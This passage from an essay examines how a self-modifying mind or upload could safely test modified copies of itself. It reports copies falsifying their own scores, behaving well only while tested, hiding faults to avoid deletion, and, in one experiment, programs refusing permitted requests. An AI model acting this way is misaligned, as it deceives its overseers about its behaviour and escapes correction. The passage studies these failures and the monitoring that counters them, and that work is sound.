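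Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The statistical gate in the previous section needed only a few thousand games because it tested for a higher average score, and a failure that happens once in a million decisions barely affects the average.

The tests also have to be independent of each other and resemble the situations the mind will face later. Three thousand games against the same opponent may reveal little more than a hundred would. Even many chess games won't show what a copy does when it finds a bug in the text interface, unless some of the tests contain such a bug.

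Testing many copies creates another problem. If a million copies all have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, about 50,000 of them will pass all 3,000 tests by luck. A mind that searches them for a clean record will find one, but that record no longer justifies the same confidence. The mind can give the copies that passed new tests. A second round of 3,000 would leave about 2,500 of these lucky copies, and a third about 125.

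### Selection can favour the copies that cheat

Now suppose that 1,000 of the million copies are wireheaded, or one in a thousand. A test that catches 99 per cent of them lets ten through. If the test never rejects a sound copy, all 999,000 sound copies pass too. If the mind then picked one of the survivors at random, it would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a wireheaded one.

But the mind tries to pick the best surviving copy rather than a random one. If it ranks the survivors by something a copy can falsify, such as each copy's own count of its wins, the ten wireheaded copies can report perfect scores and come first, and the mind then adopts one of them. Improving the test to catch 99.9 per cent of wireheaded copies would leave only one, but it would still come first. The agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment reached the top of the ranking in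 much the same way.

The ranking works properly if somebody outside the copies counts the wins. A copy that has stopped trying to win then ranks last, so choosing the highest scorer makes the mind less likely to adopt a wireheaded copy. Outside measurement therefore helps more here than a slightly better test. The mind can also use very strict tests because it has so many copies. If a stricter test wrongly rejected half of the sound copies, almost half a million would remain.

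Even an accurate score measures only part of what a mind needs. Yudkowsky imagined designers who repeatedly copy an AI, mutate the copies at random and keep the ones that play chess best. He expected this to replace general abilities with ones that work only for chess, because the tests wouldn't select for the general ones. The AI would develop an instinct to protect its pawns but not its own access to memory, because only the pawns are ever threatened.

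To preserve a trait, designers have to test for it in a range of situations, but Yudkowsky doubted that any set of tests could be as varied as the real world. He suggested leaving the goal system out of the mutations, or at least checking all its functions very carefully. He also suggested testing the AI's other components separately. This approach would be difficult for an upload, because a human brain doesn't keep its goals in a separate component.

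For a community of AIs that did reproduce in this way, Yudkowsky proposed screening each new version twice. The first screening uses a tenth of the available computing capacity and is supposed to catch every fault by itself. The second uses all of it. If the second ever catches a fault that the first missed, the AIs treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the whole process. Yudkowsky expected about a thousand faulty versions to pass the first screening and fail the second before one passed both. If he was right, the AIs would almost certainly get a warning before a disaster.

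This estimate assumes that the second screening can detect problems the first one misses. If both rely on the copy's own count of its wins, a copy that has falsified the count passes both. The second screening then finds no further problems, and the AIs may take that as a sign that the first is working perfectly.

### Faults that appear late

Sotala acknowledges that some modifications could cause long-term problems that nobody sees at first, so he wants extended tests. The chess agent that plans to fix its utility at 1 just before step 39 would pass any test that ended at step 38. The upload's delusion could also stay hidden for a long time. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one of its friends needs an ambulance in a given year, a one-year trial has an 80 per cent chance of never testing the edited belief.

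Testing more copies helps reveal a fault that a rare event triggers. If 1,000 copies with the same edit each live through one year, about 200 of them will face an emergency. The upload could also create the emergency on purpose, as in the test with the simulated friend. But if a fault always takes three years to develop, none of the 1,000 copies will show it in the first year. To find such a fault by testing, the upload must either wait or run the copies faster. At ten times normal speed, the copies would live through three years in less than four months, but they would need simulated surroundings that ran just as fast.

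Damage can also build up over many changes that each look harmless. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that wipes part of its memory through a million small decisions, none of them large enough to trigger a check. Suppose each change makes a mind 0.1 per cent worse at its original goal, which is too little for its tests to detect. After 1,000 changes, it would perform at about 37 per cent of its original level. The mind would miss this decline if it compared each copy only with the previous version, so it should also compare new copies with the original.

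Wang and colleagues suggest testing for structural incorrigibility, the loss of the ability to learn from correction, by giving every copy the same small set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. Another version tests whether the copy can unlearn a particular behaviour from a limited number of examples. A copy that performs well but no longer responds to correction should fail.

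Their own small study gives only weak evidence that this happens. They trained a simple classifier and let one version continue past a fixed limit on its training. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the same corrections then improved it by 0.0044 instead of 0.0050, about 12 per cent less. Both figures vary by more than 0.003 in either direction, so the difference could easily be noise. The proposed test still makes sense, but the study doesn't establish how often a mind would fail it.

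### Copies that behave well only during tests

A copy that knows it is being tested may behave differently after the test. Wang and colleagues mention that models can appear aligned during evaluation while pursuing other objectives elsewhere. In Shulman's procedure, the mind deletes copies that fail, so any copy that wants to keep running has a motive to hide its faults. This motive is strongest in the survival agent, whose only goal is to survive.

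A copy of an upload could easily recognize a test, because it would remember planning the tests before the mind was copied. The mind could erase that memory. Yudkowsky similarly proposed removing from the altered version everything the AI knows about how it monitors such versions. But removing such knowledge adds another difference between the tested copy and the version the mind will adopt, and a clever copy might still work out that it was being tested.

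It would help if the copies didn't mind being deleted. Shulman's paper discusses evolutionary pressures that favour groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy with that attitude would have no reason to cheat to survive. However, the modification under test might remove the attitude. Shulman also warns that such well-coordinated groups could increase the risk of overriding human values.

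Another remedy is to continue the checks after adoption and make them hard to recognize. Suppose a copy would gain 1 by abandoning its task when nobody is checking, and lose 9 if somebody caught it and deleted it. If it thinks the chance of a check is *q*, it expects to gain

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9 = 1 − 10*q*.

The copy will therefore behave well as long as it thinks *q* is above 10 per cent. This works only on a copy that cares about being deleted and can't disable the checks. The threat of deletion won't deter a copy that assigns a utility of 1 even to futures without it, but such a copy also has no reason to fake good behaviour during the original tests, so it may be easier to catch at that stage.

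### A tester with the same fault

The mind that judges the copies may have the fault it is looking for. If the upload cares mostly about ending its distress, it may judge an edit successful because the copy is calm, even if the copy is deluded. To a hedonistic agent, a copy that rates every outcome as perfect would look ideal.

Adding a second tester helps less if the two have similar weaknesses. Suppose each tester misses 1 per cent of wireheaded copies. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.01 per cent, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 wireheaded copies gets through is about 10 per cent. If half of each tester's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, both miss about 0.5 per cent, or about five of the 1,000. Two testers copied from the same mind could easily share all their blind spots.

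One answer is to keep the tester itself from being modified. Ben Goertzel's GOLEM ("goal-oriented learning meta-architecture") is a design that can be used with many kinds of AI. A separate component tests possible successors, and a powerful AI with a narrow task estimates probabilities. Goertzel argues, informally by his own account, that a system built this way may be able to keep its initial goals while becoming far more intelligent. This improves on simple self-testing because a successor that rewrites its own standard of success doesn't thereby change the standard the tester applies.

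A rigged sensor can still fool a separate tester. The tester also has to judge minds that may be much more capable than any it has seen. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, wants systems to be able to upgrade themselves in ways their earlier versions would not have foreseen, while preserving certain critical features. A tester that never changes may be unable to detect those features in a successor with a completely different design. If the system improves the tester as well, something else has to test the new tester.

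Wang and colleagues raise the same difficulty about any gate that an agent can rewrite. They suggest enforcing the gate from outside the agent, for example through an approval system, a monitor that nobody can alter while the agent runs, or hardware restrictions. For an upload, a trusted friend who controls the old copy and the decision to switch might serve the same purpose.

### What a time limit gains and loses

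If programs can run for any length of time, no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. But tests have to stop at some point, and Theorem 3 of Moser and colleagues shows that a reliable search is possible if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time.

In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. The search also limits the number of proposals it considers and how long it waits for each one. It then works by trying everything:

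1. It runs the present program for at most *T* steps and records the score.
2. It asks for the first proposal and skips it if the proposal doesn't arrive in time.
3. It runs the proposed program for at most *T* steps.
4. If the new score is higher, it returns that program. Otherwise, it goes on to the next proposal.

If *T* is 1,000 steps, generating each proposal is limited to 100 steps, and there are at most 50 proposals, the search takes at most 1,000 + 50 × 1,100 = 56,000 steps, not counting bookkeeping. Any program it returns has a higher score. If all the proposals arrive in time and at least one has a higher score, the search is certain to find one.

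The candidate that runs the gate and does the opposite defeats other gates, but it is harmless here. It would have to run a search that takes more than *T* steps, so it can't finish within *T* steps and scores 0.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to programs that interact with their surroundings. Their extension requires finitely many possible actions and observations, a test that uses exact, computable probabilities and rewards, and a limit on how much each program computes per step. A chess match against a simulated opponent could meet these conditions, but a test of whether an upload is a good friend almost certainly could not.

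The guarantee also applies only to the score within the time limit. Proposition 2 in the same paper gives a series of changes that raise this score every time while making the program worse. Take *k* = 5, which means ten tasks and five changes. The original program solves all ten tasks but takes slightly too long over each, so its tested score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each change makes the program solve one task quickly and give up on another:

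| Changes adopted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Judged by its own score, the gate is right to accept every change, since that score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. This happens without any cheating or falsification, and no program needs to know that the gate exists. A test of modified copies could go wrong in the same way if it rewarded an upload for being cheerful within a week of a loss but ignored how well the upload looked after its friends over the following years.

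Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed time limit for most tests and an occasional retest with a longer one. With enough time, the original program would score 10 and the latest one 5, which would expose the decline. If the gate had run the longer test after every second change, it would have detected the decline when the true score had fallen to 8. The mind would also need to have kept the original program to revert to. It is still unknown how fast the true score can fall if the system that proposes changes adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

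### Measuring drift from the starting point

In *SAHOO* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues tried to detect gradual decline by comparing a system with its starting point. They tested a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 63 programming problems, 63 school mathematics problems and 63 questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. The model answered each one, received feedback and tried again, for up to 20 cycles. This is a fairly weak form of self-improvement, because the model revised its answers in response to new prompts and did not edit its own code.

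Their main measure, the Goal Drift Index, compares the model's current output with its original output in four ways:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × overall distribution.

Each term measures how much the output has changed. If the changes are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, in that order, the index is about 0.35, which is below the limit of 0.44 at which the process was supposed to stop. The process was also supposed to stop if the model broke all of its explicit constraints in one cycle or seemed too likely to lose its earlier gains.

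| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Mean drift index | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the safeguards allowed substantial improvement while keeping drift under control. The experiment can't really show this, because they never ran the same cycles without the safeguards, and drift might have stayed just as low anyway. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer (27.5 and 91.5 per cent) and for the number of tasks the researchers used to set their limits (6 and 18).

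The truthfulness results are the most relevant to wireheading. The quality score rose slightly, but the model broke its constraints 170 times, including 91 cases of made-up information and 48 of overconfidence. The average drift index stayed well below the limit, so the explicit checks for fabrication revealed most of what had gone wrong.

This is to be expected from an index that measures changes in output rather than in goals. A chess program that reports "I won the game" instead of "I lost the game" has changed only one word of its output, while a program that replaces a wrong solution with a correct one may change almost all of it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a fault that was present at the start, and that human oversight may not work on a very capable or deceptive system.

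### When a tested improvement stops being safe

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, ran more informative experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to carry out requests from users with permission and refuse the rest. The original programs were correct but slow or expensive to run, and most of the edits aimed to make them cheaper to run. The experiments kept an independent record of what each program did, so a program could not get a good result by refusing every request.

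One typical edit made a program store the fact that a user had permission and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. This took less computation and passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that somebody else could withdraw the permission without changing the version number. The edited program kept acting on the withdrawn permission. The original was still correct because it checked every time.

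In 72 separate runs, the researchers introduced a change of this kind after four generations of edits. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although all of them had passed full testing earlier. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted requests instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The researchers then continued the runs with updated tests, but varied which programs had to pass them:

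| Programs that had to pass the updated tests | Unsafe at the end, updated tests | Unsafe at the end, independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to be edited next | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program to be run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Checking the starting point for the next edit therefore did not make the running program safer. A system has to check the program it is about to run, even if that program has passed its tests before.

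A second experiment used parts of two existing systems for evolving programs, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept the same unsafe program through 100 edits because that program still had a high score from before the rules changed. The archive in each of those runs also contained a correct program. When the researchers ranked the same programs with current tests, none of the chosen programs was unsafe on those tests, although six failed independent tests. In a shorter comparison of 60 edits, updating the old scores reduced the number of unsafe programs from 22 to 0, or from 25 to 3 on the independent tests.

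The old scores in this experiment made a failed program look successful. This resembles wireheading but isn't, because no program falsified its score. A mind that adopts a modified copy and then relies on the original test results could also mistake failure for success when its circumstances change.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when all the proposed changes fail, keeping the present version can seem cautious but leave an existing fault in place. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose two repairs for each of 42 failed programs. Both repairs failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Claude. In all 14 cases, keeping the present program left it unsafe, while returning to the original program made it safe.

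Returning to the original also helped with repairs. Three other language models started from the same 42 failed programs and edited either the failed version or the original for six generations. Fourteen programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. The difference came mostly from Qwen3 Coder, and one of the other two models repaired all its programs either way.

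These safeguards did not prevent useful improvement. In a larger experiment with 288 sets of matched runs, two versions of the procedure ended with only correct programs and still reduced the computation needed to run them by more than 43 per cent on average. One tested every candidate fully from the start, and the other could also return to an earlier program that passed the current tests. The reduction doesn't account for the computation used in testing, so checking a program that runs only a few times might take more computation than it saves.

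The original programs in these experiments were all correct, and the researchers knew exactly what counted as permission, controlled the tests and kept the editing models fixed. Shulman's procedure would have to work without most of these advantages. An upload may not have a sound original to return to, because a mind that wants to delude itself about its friends already has conflicting wishes. If neither the original nor any later version passes the current tests, Zhang and colleagues' system stops running until one does. This is reasonable for a program that checks permissions, but an upload would have to agree to be switched off, and somebody else would have to decide when to switch it back on.
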